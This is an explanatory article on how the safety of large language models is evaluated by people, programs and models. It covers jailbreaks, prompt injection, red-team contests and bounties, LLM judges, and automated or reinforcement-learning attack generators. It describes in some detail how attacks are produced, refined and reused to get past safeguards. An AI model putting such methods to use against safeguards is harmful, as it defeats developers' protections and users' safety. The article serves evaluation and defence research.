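# Human, automated and model-based methods of evaluating the safety of large language models

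## What is a safety evaluation, and which roles can people, programs and models play in it?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, and so do agents, which also take actions such as searching the web, running code or sending messages. A safety evaluation is an organised attempt to find out whether a model, or the system around it, behaves in ways that could harm its users or other people. Evaluators call the model or system under test the target model. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes safety evaluation from ordinary evaluation, which measures accuracy, fluency and reasoning. Safety evaluation covers matters such as toxicity, bias, truthfulness and resistance to manipulation, and a fluent, accurate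 model can still do badly on all of them.

Every safety evaluation involves two jobs, producing the tests and judging the answers. People, fixed programs and other models can do either job. Some of the confusion about "human" and "automated" evaluation arises because writers do not specify which job they mean.

### Basic terms

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and many add a separate classifier that blocks harmful exchanges. Such protections are called safeguards. Red-teaming means trying to make a target model behave unsafely in order to find its failures. The name comes from military exercises, in which a red team plays the enemy. The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) distinguishes red-teaming from hacking because red-teaming is a controlled process, which the model's own developer typically runs.

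A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. *RICoTA* (2025) traces the word to the circumvention of restrictions on private computer systems. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and these make the model act against its user's intent. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in a prompt injection. For example, a shopper might ask an assistant to compare three kettles, and a prompt injection hidden on one seller's page might make the assistant recommend that seller.

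The term "prompt injection" is used in different ways. The US standards agency NIST, in a report on attacks against machine learning, treated jailbreaking as part of "direct" prompt injection and called hidden instructions "indirect" prompt injection. The programmer Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called that a misclassification. Readers therefore need to check which meaning a source uses when it reports a figure for "prompt injection".

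### One evaluation, step by step

Testing whether a chat model will write false news takes five steps: choosing the behaviours to test, producing inputs, running the target model, judging each answer and adding up the results. HarmBench, a well-known test suite, follows the same order. According to Liu and colleagues, it converts a list of harmful behaviours into test inputs, passes the target's answers to classifiers and calculates a success rate.

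After choosing a behaviour to test, evaluators need to decide what would count as a failure before they see any answers. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of public AI institutes, asks evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring and to state what they exclude. "False news" is too vague by that standard because it might or might not include satire. Researchers often leave their definitions open. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model used as a judge.

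The evaluator in the example then writes the inputs, which are ten requests, each for an invented news item on a harmless subject such as a football transfer, a new flavour of crisps or the closure of a local library. If every model receives the same ten requests, they form a static benchmark. If the evaluator rewords a request in response to each refusal, the test becomes an adaptive attack. A program or a model could also write the requests, which is called automated test generation. Real collections are larger. AdvBench, the dataset that the papers in Wan and colleagues' review reused most often, contains 520 requests.

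The settings used to run the target model affect its outputs. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record how much randomness they allow in the model's replies, which company's servers run the model, and whether the safeguards are on. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the same input can produce different outputs. In the example, the safeguards stay on and the evaluator collects one answer to each request.

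The judge decides whether an answer is unsafe. It may be a person, a rule (such as a search for phrases like "I'm sorry") or a model. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the now common phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" for language models that score, rank or select. Such a judge often uses a rubric, a written scale that states what an answer must contain to earn each score.

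The usual way to add up the verdicts is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

"Success" here means success for the attacker, so a high ASR is a bad result for the target. An "attempt" may include several tries, since many studies try each request repeatedly and count it as a success if any try works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects the ASR. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, the chance of success rises from 1% with a single try to about 60% with 90 tries, even though the attack itself is no better.

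They also ran an experiment of this kind on Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. They gave it 50 harmful requests in their original wording, without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, their model judge counted no successes. With 100 answers per request, it counted a success on half of the requests, although some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic. Evaluators should therefore report the number of tries per request with an ASR. The same would apply to the figure for the ten news requests if the evaluator asked each one again.

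### The same ten answers under two standards

Suppose the target declines five of the ten requests. Of the five answers it gives, two are plain jokes, one is a believable story labeled as invented, and two are believable stories with no label. A strict judge counts every answer that supplies the requested item as unsafe, while a lenient judge counts only those that could mislead a reader.

| Answer | Number | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
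|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the request | 5 | safe | safe |
| Obvious joke | 2 | unsafe | safe |
| Believable story, labelled as invented | 1 | unsafe | safe |
| Believable story, no label | 2 | unsafe | unsafe |
| **ASR** | 10 | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% |

Neither judge has made a mistake. The strict judge measures whether the model did what the user asked, and the lenient judge measures whether the result could cause harm. Wan and colleagues call these instruction compliance and harmful consequence. They give a similar example in which a model under attack writes a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. A keyword rule counts this as a successful attack because the answer contains no refusal phrase, while a human reader may conclude that the answer could not harm anyone.

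Some judges can apply either standard. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a model trained to sort text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Controversial cases count as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. On the ten news items, a judge that classed the jokes and the labelled story as controversial would give 50% in one mode and 20% in the other.

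Measured differences can be larger than that. In one of Wan and colleagues' comparisons, a model rated 1,040 answers for harm from 1 to 5. The ASR was 4.6% when every rating of 3 or more counted as a success, and 1.3% when only the maximum rating did, as in some published studies. Nguyen and colleagues found a wider gap for attacks that pass requests through languages with little training data. Across 150 request-model pairs, keyword matching counted 144 successes (96.0%) and a model judge counted four (2.7%). Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers that a scoring model had selected from one of the target models, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such an answer as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't help the attacker.

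*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) concludes that a judge's score never depends on the target model alone. It also depends on where the boundary of harm is drawn, the judge's instructions and how disputed answers are handled. This is one reason attack success rates (ASR) from different studies are hard to compare.

### Two ways of sorting the methods

Liu and colleagues sort the methods of safety evaluation by evaluator, into human, rule-based and model-based. Their examples show that "evaluator" means the judge. The human group includes studies in which people rated how well a model's output fitted Australian values, or labelled chatbot replies for harm, bias and misinformation. The rule-based group includes a copyright test that measures the longest stretch of text an answer shares with a protected work. The model-based group includes GPT-4, prompted with instructions for rating answers, and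 Llama Guard, which Meta trained to label exchanges as safe or unsafe. The survey covers the production of tests separately, under datasets and toolkits.

Other classifications divide the same job more finely. *S-Eval* (2024) lists manual annotation, rule matching, commercial moderation services and prompted models. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) leaves people out and splits automated judges into rules, specially trained models, general chat models and groups of models that debate a verdict. Rules can also check more than wording, and *AgentAuditor* (2025) explains that for agents they generally check what the agent changed in its environment and which tools it called. Of the 76 papers in Wan and colleagues' review, 39 used trained classifiers, 35 used prompted language models, 14 used keyword matching and 13 used people, often in combination.

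Discussions of red-teaming often use a different but similar classification from the survey's: human red-teaming, automated test generation and model-based evaluation. The first two are mainly ways of producing tests, whereas the third is a way of judging answers, so the three are not competing options. An evaluator who generates ten thousand inputs by machine still needs a way to judge the answers. Perez and colleagues combined automated test generation with model-based evaluation in 2022. *RICoTA* reports that they automated the writing of test cases with the help of an existing toxicity classifier.

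The word "automated" is ambiguous in the same way. NAAIMES defines an automated evaluation as one in which no person directly judges the individual items, whoever wrote them. By that definition, an evaluation with ten handwritten news requests is automated if a model is the judge, but one with ten thousand machine-written requests is not if people do the judging. In the literature on automated red-teaming, "automated" more often describes how the attacks are produced.

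### Two jobs and three performers

It is clearer to ask two questions about any method: who or what produces the tests, and who or what judges the answers? Evaluation software already separates these roles. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a framework that assigns different roles to a model that generates or transforms attacks, the target, and a model that judges the responses. JailbreakEval, one of the toolkits in Liu and colleagues' survey, only judges answers that users supply along with the inputs. The table applies the two questions to six common methods.

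| Method | Who produces the tests | Who judges the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd contest with human judges | **People:** participants write their own inputs | **People:** a panel applies the contest's rules |
| Bug bounty | **People:** outsiders look for failures in return for a reward | **People:** the company's staff check each report |
| Static benchmark scored by keywords | **Fixed program:** sends a stored list unchanged | **Fixed program:** searches for refusal phrases |
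| Static benchmark scored by a model | **Fixed program:** sends a stored list unchanged | **Model:** rates each answer |
| Search attack with a model judge | **Model or fixed program:** revises the input after each failure | **Model:** scores each try |
| Automated auditor | **Model:** plays a user or sets up a scenario over many turns | **Model:** reads the whole transcript |

The two static benchmarks can use identical inputs and still produce very different rates because their judges differ. People can also write attacks and have a model judge the answers, or judge the answers to machine-written tests themselves. NIST's ARIA pilot combines feedback from human testers with expert annotation, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, so people do both the testing and the judging.

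In a search attack, writing the tests and judging the answers are separate but linked jobs. One method in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison uses one model to rewrite the request and another to judge each round, and it can stop early when the judge reports a success. The judge's verdicts therefore help determine which tests are created. A judge that sometimes counts a harmless answer as a success (a false positive) does more damage here than in a static benchmark, because a search through many candidates gives it many chances to make this mistake.

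The table's entries for fixed programs omit a good deal of human work. Somebody wrote the stored list, or told a model to write it, and somebody chose the refusal phrases. The same is true of a model judge's rubric. The table also has no column for choosing the behaviours or adding up the results, although both can change the final figure. Some studies do not fit the table at all. For example, a human uplift study scores people's performance to measure whether a model helps them carry out a task better than, say, an internet search would.

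Evaluators in the same row can have different employers. The developer's own staff, a paid contractor, a government institute and an unpaid researcher could all run the same search attack, but they might not have the same access. Staff can often switch safeguards off or examine the model's internal workings, while an outsider may have only the public product. They may also differ in how free they are to publish an embarrassing result. NAAIMES, which wrote its guide for third-party evaluators, notes that they often have limited resources, which restricts how many tests they can run and how many answers a person can check.

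## What do human red-teamers find, and where do they fall short?

Human red-teamers are usually a developer's own staff testing its products, specialists testing for dangers in their field, members of the public competing in a contest, or outsiders reporting failures for a bounty.

An early and much-cited study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, used a fifth group, paid members of the public with no special training. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers, most through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. The researchers asked them to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations.

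The study collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with and without safety training. On an automatic harm score, models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other kinds showed no such trend. The testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model. The models are long out of date, but the study remains useful because the researchers recorded how the testers behaved.

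### The four forms

Microsoft set up its in-house AI Red Team in 2018. By October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 generative AI products, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The team starts from a harm that could occur in the real world and works backwards to how an attacker or an ordinary user might cause it. The testers are employees, so their pay doesn't depend on winning a prize, and they can examine a whole product, including its databases, filters and conventional software. They hand their findings to the product teams, who develop the fixes.

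Outside specialists usually work by agreement with the developer. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) gives examples such as Thorn, which advised on child safety, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which advised on elections. Some specialists test the public product, and others receive a version with different protections. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had much deeper access under voluntary agreements. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they received unreleased safeguards, models with and without protection, lists of known vulnerabilities and live classifier scores. With live scores, a tester can see whether a revised attack has come closer to passing. The two bodies reported vulnerabilities to Anthropic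 and advised it on monitoring and on what evidence of safety it needed.

Open contests admit far more people but give them much less information. The company Gray Swan ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, in which almost 2,000 participants attacked AI agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios, each with a simulated set of tools for the agent and a forbidden goal for the participants, such as making a medical clerk's assistant disclose another patient's records. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, but they got immediate feedback. An automated judge ruled first, and Gray Swan says the UK institute reviewed all the appeals that needed a person. The $171,800 prize pool rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being first to break a target.

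The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, a rate of about 3.4%. The organisers report an overall attack success rate of 12.7% because they divided successes by user sessions instead of by attempts. Instructions hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of target behaviour. The organisers selected 4,700 of the attacks for a benchmark.

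Such contests are now held regularly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against agents running in software that companies ship.

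In a bug bounty, the developer defines in advance which failures it will pay for. The best-documented example, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), tested Anthropic's safeguards of the same name, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The researchers invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Testers received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a description of the system's design. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a field. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got the chatbot to answer, and for most of the programme testers could retry once after feedback. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

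### What people contribute

Inventive testers can find a weakness that calls for a redesign. The government teams developed a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not detect them. Anthropic restructured the safeguard in response, because patching that one attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. People close to the model can also think of new attacks. Ganguli and colleagues' own staff, testing informally, found that a model would misbehave when asked to play a malicious character, a class of attack missing from the crowdworkers' data.

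People also attack parts of a system that the organisers did not mean to test. One report in the classifier bounty looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a deployment error, which let a little more text through after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the automatic grader rather than defeating the safeguards, for instance with answers that gained points by being very long.

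Knowledge of a field helps testers both find and recognise failures. Microsoft's testers, who know conventional software security, found that an AI video application used an outdated component that might have let an attacker reach internal resources. No set of chat prompts would have revealed the problem, because it was in the application rather than the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that model judges worked well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science, where the team turned to specialists.

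Two red-teaming exercises run by Singapore's government show the value of knowing a language and a culture. In the first, in late 2024, over 350 participants from nine countries tested four models for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The second tested whether AI applications leak data. It had more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, whose backgrounds included linguistics and sociology as well as computing, according to *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. The organisers told GovInsider that these participants found more pronounced weaknesses in regional languages than in English (*Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*).

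Microsoft had a more encouraging result with its Phi-3.5 models. Although their safety training was only in English, their refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The two findings are compatible because those three languages are much more common in training data than many regional languages. Microsoft's team cautioned that the result might not hold for less common languages.

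Long conversations can reveal failures that a single question misses. Ganguli and colleagues show conversations in which the assistant at first went along with a harmful line of questioning and refused only later, as the requests got worse. Anyone who judged only the final reply would have called the model safe. Microsoft's team has also held long conversations while playing a distressed user, such as someone who has lost a relative or who talks about self-harm. The tester has to judge how a reply would affect a vulnerable person who isn't attacking the model. Microsoft is developing guidelines for this with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

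Finally, people notice harms that nobody has listed in advance. When reviewers sorted 1,000 of the crowdworkers' attacks into 20 topics, "Other" was among the common labels. The wider collection also included small groups of attacks the researchers had not expected, such as attacks about animal abuse. Microsoft's team asked what a more persuasive model might make possible and built a working prototype of an automated voice scam. An existing benchmark could not have prompted that test, because benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined.

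### Uneven skill and repeated tricks

The number of testers is a poor measure of how hard a system has been tested, because a large group may include only a few effective testers. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, about 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much better than others at drawing out harmful replies. The main results held when the researchers adjusted for both differences. Anthropic later opened a version of its classifiers to the public, and 13,960 people tried it. Only 339 got past the first of eight questions, and four got past all eight, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Many of the others were probably just curious.

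Testers also reuse tricks that work. Some crowdworkers wrote one sentence with blanks and filled in different words each time, which made sense because they were paid per task. More skilled participants did something similar in the 2025 agent contest. Its organisers compared the wording of successful attacks and found clusters of nearly identical texts aimed at different goals. One template, with little more than the goal changed, produced violations in 58% of the target behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. This is evidence that models from different companies share weaknesses. It also means that the contest's 62,000 successes represent far fewer than 62,000 ideas, and the prizes for the number of successful attacks gave participants a reason to reuse what worked.

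### Results that nobody can rerun

A contest cannot be repeated with new models in the way a static benchmark can, because participants have learned from the first round and the organisers usually change the targets. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the 2025 contest and 3.2% in the one that Dziemian and colleagues describe, but these figures do not show whether agents have become safer, because the models, scenarios, participants and mix of attacks were all different. Results can also depend on when a model enters a contest. OpenAI's o3 was added to the 2025 contest late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its ASR, presumably because participants had already had time to practise.

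One partial remedy is to save the attacks and replay them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a replay of attacks from the company's bounty programme, in which the earlier classifiers blocked 93.1% and the newer ones 98.3%. The comparison is fair in that both systems faced the same attacks, but nobody had designed those attacks against the newer system. The replayed attacks were also static, whereas a person facing the newer system would have changed tactics after the first failure.

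### Thin coverage of languages and fields

In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it did most of its red-teaming in English, typically from the perspective of people in the United States. Exercises like Singapore's help fill this gap, but 80 people spread over 14 countries can test only a little in each language.

Crowdworkers may also test specialist subjects poorly. The models in the crowdworker study had learned some Python, yet none of the 38,961 attacks asked for harmful code. Some attacks asked about explosives or drugs, but Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether the workers had the expertise to tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one. The researchers had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity. More specific instructions would probably have produced some attacks involving code, but they might also have steered workers away from their own ideas, and the researchers did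 not know how to balance the two.

Bounties have the opposite weakness, since they direct much effort at a few questions. In the classifier bounty, participants submitted four successful reports for the hardest of the ten questions and more than 30 for the easiest. A different set of ten could have made the same safeguard look much stronger or weaker.

### Harm to testers

Red-teamers read material that most people would avoid, and often have to prompt the model to produce it. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that testers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing content, and recommend that teams provide mental health support and let people step away when they need to.

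To protect the workers in their study, Ganguli and colleagues warned them in advance and let them choose topics within their own tolerance. Those who reviewed other workers' conversations could preview a text and skip it, and shared a chat channel with one another and the research staff. In a survey, reviewers reported low levels of negative emotion and higher levels of positive emotion, and some called the work fun. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the survey was optional, the people most upset by the work may have left before answering, and it did not cover staff who do such work for years.

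Protecting testers by letting them choose their own topics can also reduce coverage. Child abuse and self-harm were among the less common topics in the crowdworkers' attacks. The study did not establish why, but testers who have a choice will understandably tend to avoid the most distressing topics, so developers need another way to test those.

### From "nobody broke it" to "it is safe"

Sharma and colleagues estimated that testers in the classifier bounty spent 4,720 hours on the system, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The testers submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. These results do not by themselves show that the system was safe.

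The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, so the company could not have released it in that form. Testers also extracted some harmful information, although nobody broke the system in the narrow sense the test used. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard.

Later versions refused far less, and people found universal jailbreaks in some of them. In the public demonstration of February 2025, the safeguards held for five days. Then four participants passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four more systems. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

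| System | Testing effort | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, closed bounty | about 4,720 hours | not counted this way | none |
| Public demonstration | about 3,700 hours | not counted this way | one, plus one borderline |
| Separate checks on input and output | 695,000 queries | 13 | four, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 queries | 2 | one, after 100 hours |
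| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 queries | 5 | none in the bounty, but outside experts found some |
| Version built for everyday use | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 1 | none |

The fifth row is the clearest counterexample. Bounty hunters sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers outside the programme later found several, using considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty result was accurate, but it showed only what those participants could find. The last row is the strongest result so far, though it comes from the same kind of programme and from fewer queries.

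Testing that produces no successes can still put an upper limit on how often they occur. If successes arrive at random, at a constant average rate per hour of testing, and *T* hours pass without one, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *T*. For 4,720 hours, that means fewer than one success per 1,570 hours, approximately. But the calculation treats all hours as equal, and they are not. The 183 active testers averaged about 26 hours each, while the four people who passed every question in the public demonstration each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average, by Anthropic's estimate. The systems and questions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a typical participant in the bounty may have stopped too early.

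Feffer and Sinha (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Still, the effort red-teamers spend finding a failure, or searching without finding one, indicates how much effort an attacker needs. This is a weaker claim than saying a model is safe, and the evidence for it is good. Before the classifiers, anybody could find working universal jailbreaks for most models online. In the demonstration, skilled people needed a week's work or more. Even those who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and an automatic grader told them when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. On seven of the eight questions, the answers participants obtained were also less detailed than an unprotected model's, although Anthropic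 thinks this is largely because participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark.

The estimate of effort applies only to the person who discovers a jailbreak, since anyone who reads about it afterwards can copy it in minutes. Anthropic therefore treats publicly known universal jailbreaks as the most important threat and relies on monitoring, bounties and rapid retraining to shorten how long each one works. The estimate also holds only if attackers work at the same speed as the testers. The government teams have built a system that automatically refines attacks, and they used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, so an estimate in human hours can quickly go out of date.

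## How are safety tests generated automatically, and where does that fail?

Automated methods of generating tests, such as the government teams' system for refining jailbreaks, differ mainly in how much they adapt to the model being tested. A static benchmark does not adapt. A language model can write new inputs in bulk, a search can revise them after each answer, and an automated auditor adapts with every message.

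### Fixed lists and templates

A template is a text with blanks that a program fills in. For example, a template might describe an old and a young customer in a phone shop and ask which one could not work the phone, even though the text does not say. A model that always picks the old customer shows a bias. The program can produce many more questions by swapping in other pairs of people. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) uses templates of this kind and contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions.

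In 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford ran five static benchmarks on 24 models for *HELM Safety*: BBQ, 100 plainly unsafe requests, 321 requests from HarmBench, 450 prompts that also check for excessive refusal, and the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers wrote. They wanted results that readers could compare across models, because few existed at the time. Of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, evaluators had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024. GPT-4o had no published result on any of the five benchmarks in *HELM Safety*.

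Newer suites use several benchmarks for each kind of failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assembled three to five benchmarks for each of ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), and held back one more for each. AI agents then retrained small models to improve their scores, seeing the scores but never the test questions. When the agents optimised for several benchmarks at once, the best method also improved results on the held-back benchmark for all ten failures. When they optimised for only one, the improvements did not generalise. A model can therefore do well on one fixed test without becoming safer in general, even if the questions stay secret.

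Most benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic gives this as one reason why evaluations become obsolete. The other is that models improve until a test no longer measures what its designers wanted to know. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) gave four older collections of harmful requests to eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No collection had an ASR above 8% on any model, and one of them, HarmfulQ, had no successes on four of the eight. Evaluators can't compare models with a test that they all pass. The figures don't show why the rates were so low. Developers may have trained on these requests, or the models may have learned to refuse plainly harmful requests of any kind, which would be real progress.

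### Tests that a language model writes

Test questions can come from a generator instead of a fixed list. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which one model writes test questions, the target answers them, and a classifier flags the harmful answers. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and Gopher also wrote the questions. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher that estimated the probability that a reply was offensive.

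In the simplest version, the generator received only the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Only about 2% of the questions were themselves offensive, so an ordinary user could have run into many of these failures.

The researchers then used the failures to write harder tests in three ways. First, they showed the generator five earlier questions as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. A question's chance of being chosen was proportional to *e*^(*r*/0.1), where *r* was the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with *r* = 0.9 was about 55 times as likely to be chosen as one with *r* = 0.5. Second, they trained the generator on the questions that had succeeded. The third and most effective method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts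 a model to produce more of the results it is rewarded for. It raised the share of offensive replies to over 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the generator had converged on questions about what someone would do if nobody could see them.

Perez and colleagues used the same approach to find that the chatbot also repeated text from its training data and gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own contact details. In generated conversations of several turns, one offensive reply made later offensive replies more likely.

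A run without failures is harder to interpret, because it is evidence that the target is safe only on the kinds of question the generator tends to write. The generator inherits biases from its training text, so it may rarely write about some groups of people or some topics. Perez and colleagues tried to compensate by generating hundreds of thousands of questions, and they also advised developers to prompt the generator for particular subjects.

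### The adaptive loop

More adaptive methods repeat five steps:

1. Propose one or more tests.
2. Run them on the target.
3. Score the answers.
4. Keep the tests that scored best.
5. Revise them, and start again.

A search changes the tests but not the generator. In some searches, a model reads the target's refusal and rewrites the request, which requires only an ordinary user's access. Other searches alter small pieces of the text and use the target's internal workings to calculate which alterations are most promising, so only someone with a copy of the target can run them.

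Reinforcement learning changes the generator instead. It doesn't need to store the best tests, because training makes the generator more likely to write similar ones. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used a common form of this training. The generator wrote 16 tests for each harmful behaviour and received a reward of 1 for every success and 0 for every failure. The training program then calculated an "advantage" for each test:

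advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

A positive advantage makes the generator more likely to write that kind of test again, and a negative one makes it less likely. If four of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that behaviour. The method therefore works poorly until the generator has some successes. In Tava's experiment, the generator learned from about 39% of the groups of 16 at the start and 89% at the end.

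Reinforcement learning, like search, magnifies the scorer's mistakes because both optimise for whatever the scorer rewards. When a classifier produces many false positives, Perez and colleagues recommend that other classifiers or people check the results. False negatives are worse because the results then omit tests that exposed real failures.

Random error has a similar effect, even when the scorer has no consistent bias. Chen and colleagues reported the best of roughly 150 scored methods for retraining a model, and warned that choosing the maximum of many noisy scores biases the result upwards. If 150 candidates were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the best score would be about five points too high on average. Retesting the winner on fresh tests removes this bias, and Chen and colleagues did use a separate evaluation that played no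 part in the selection.

### Why generators repeat themselves

The generator was rewarded for eliciting offensive replies, not for finding new kinds of failure, so it had little incentive to move beyond questions about invisibility. Perez and colleagues had foreseen this problem and penalised the generator for moving too far from its original style of writing. The 78% figure came from the weakest penalty they tested. A stronger penalty preserved more variety but lowered the success rate.

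Tava measured how the variety of attacks changed during training. In three runs, a generator learned to attack a second model while that model learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. After 24 updates, the average distance in meaning between attacks on the same behaviour was 61% to 63% of its value before training. Over the same period, the share of first attempts that succeeded against the original, untrained target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The success rate alone would not have revealed the loss of variety.

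In two of the runs, variety rose at first, to 1.4 and 1.7 times its original level, before falling, so a check early in training would have missed the problem. The experiment was small, with 26 test behaviours and fairly small open models. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing most of the results, so the statistical intervals suggest more certainty than is warranted. The loss of variety was consistent across the runs, though, and it reproduced an earlier study's finding.

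As in the 2025 agent contest, the number of successful attacks can be far higher than the number of separate weaknesses. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes a way to train a generator to cover many kinds of successful attack instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring ones. About 93% of its 1,024 generated attacks succeeded, but only 134 counted as unique, which was still the best result in the comparison. An older version of the method had a similar success rate, but its outputs were nearly identical to one another. A third generator produced more varied wording but succeeded only 7% of the time.

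Developers can also reward the generator for variety, with mixed results. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the generator received a higher reward for attacks that differed from a set of reference attacks. It became slightly less successful on the kinds of task it had trained on but more successful on new kinds, which is worthwhile for an evaluator looking for unknown failures. With some settings, including those that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed for reasons the researchers could not explain, and almost no attacks succeeded.

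### Keeping the best test of each kind

Another solution is to make tests compete only with others of the same kind. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a search with a single harmfulness score can repeatedly select the same family of attacks. MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015, avoids this by dividing the possible solutions into a grid and keeping the best one in each cell, even if it is weaker than solutions in other cells.

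*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to safety tests. One side of its grid lists ten kinds of harm, and the other lists ten styles of attack. At each step, a program picks a stored test and a cell to improve, and a model rewrites the test to suit that cell. The target model answers the new test, and a judge compares this answer with the one from the cell's current test. The program keeps whichever test drew the more harmful answer.

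A grid of three harms by three styles illustrates this. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 10, with 10 the most harmful. Each round tries two new tests, and arrows mark the cells that changed.

| | Plain request | Fictional story | Misspelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False news** | 2 | 6 | empty → 2 (round 1) |
| **Insults** | 1 | empty → 5 (round 1) | 3 |
| **Bad medical advice** | empty | 2 → 7 (round 2) | 1 |

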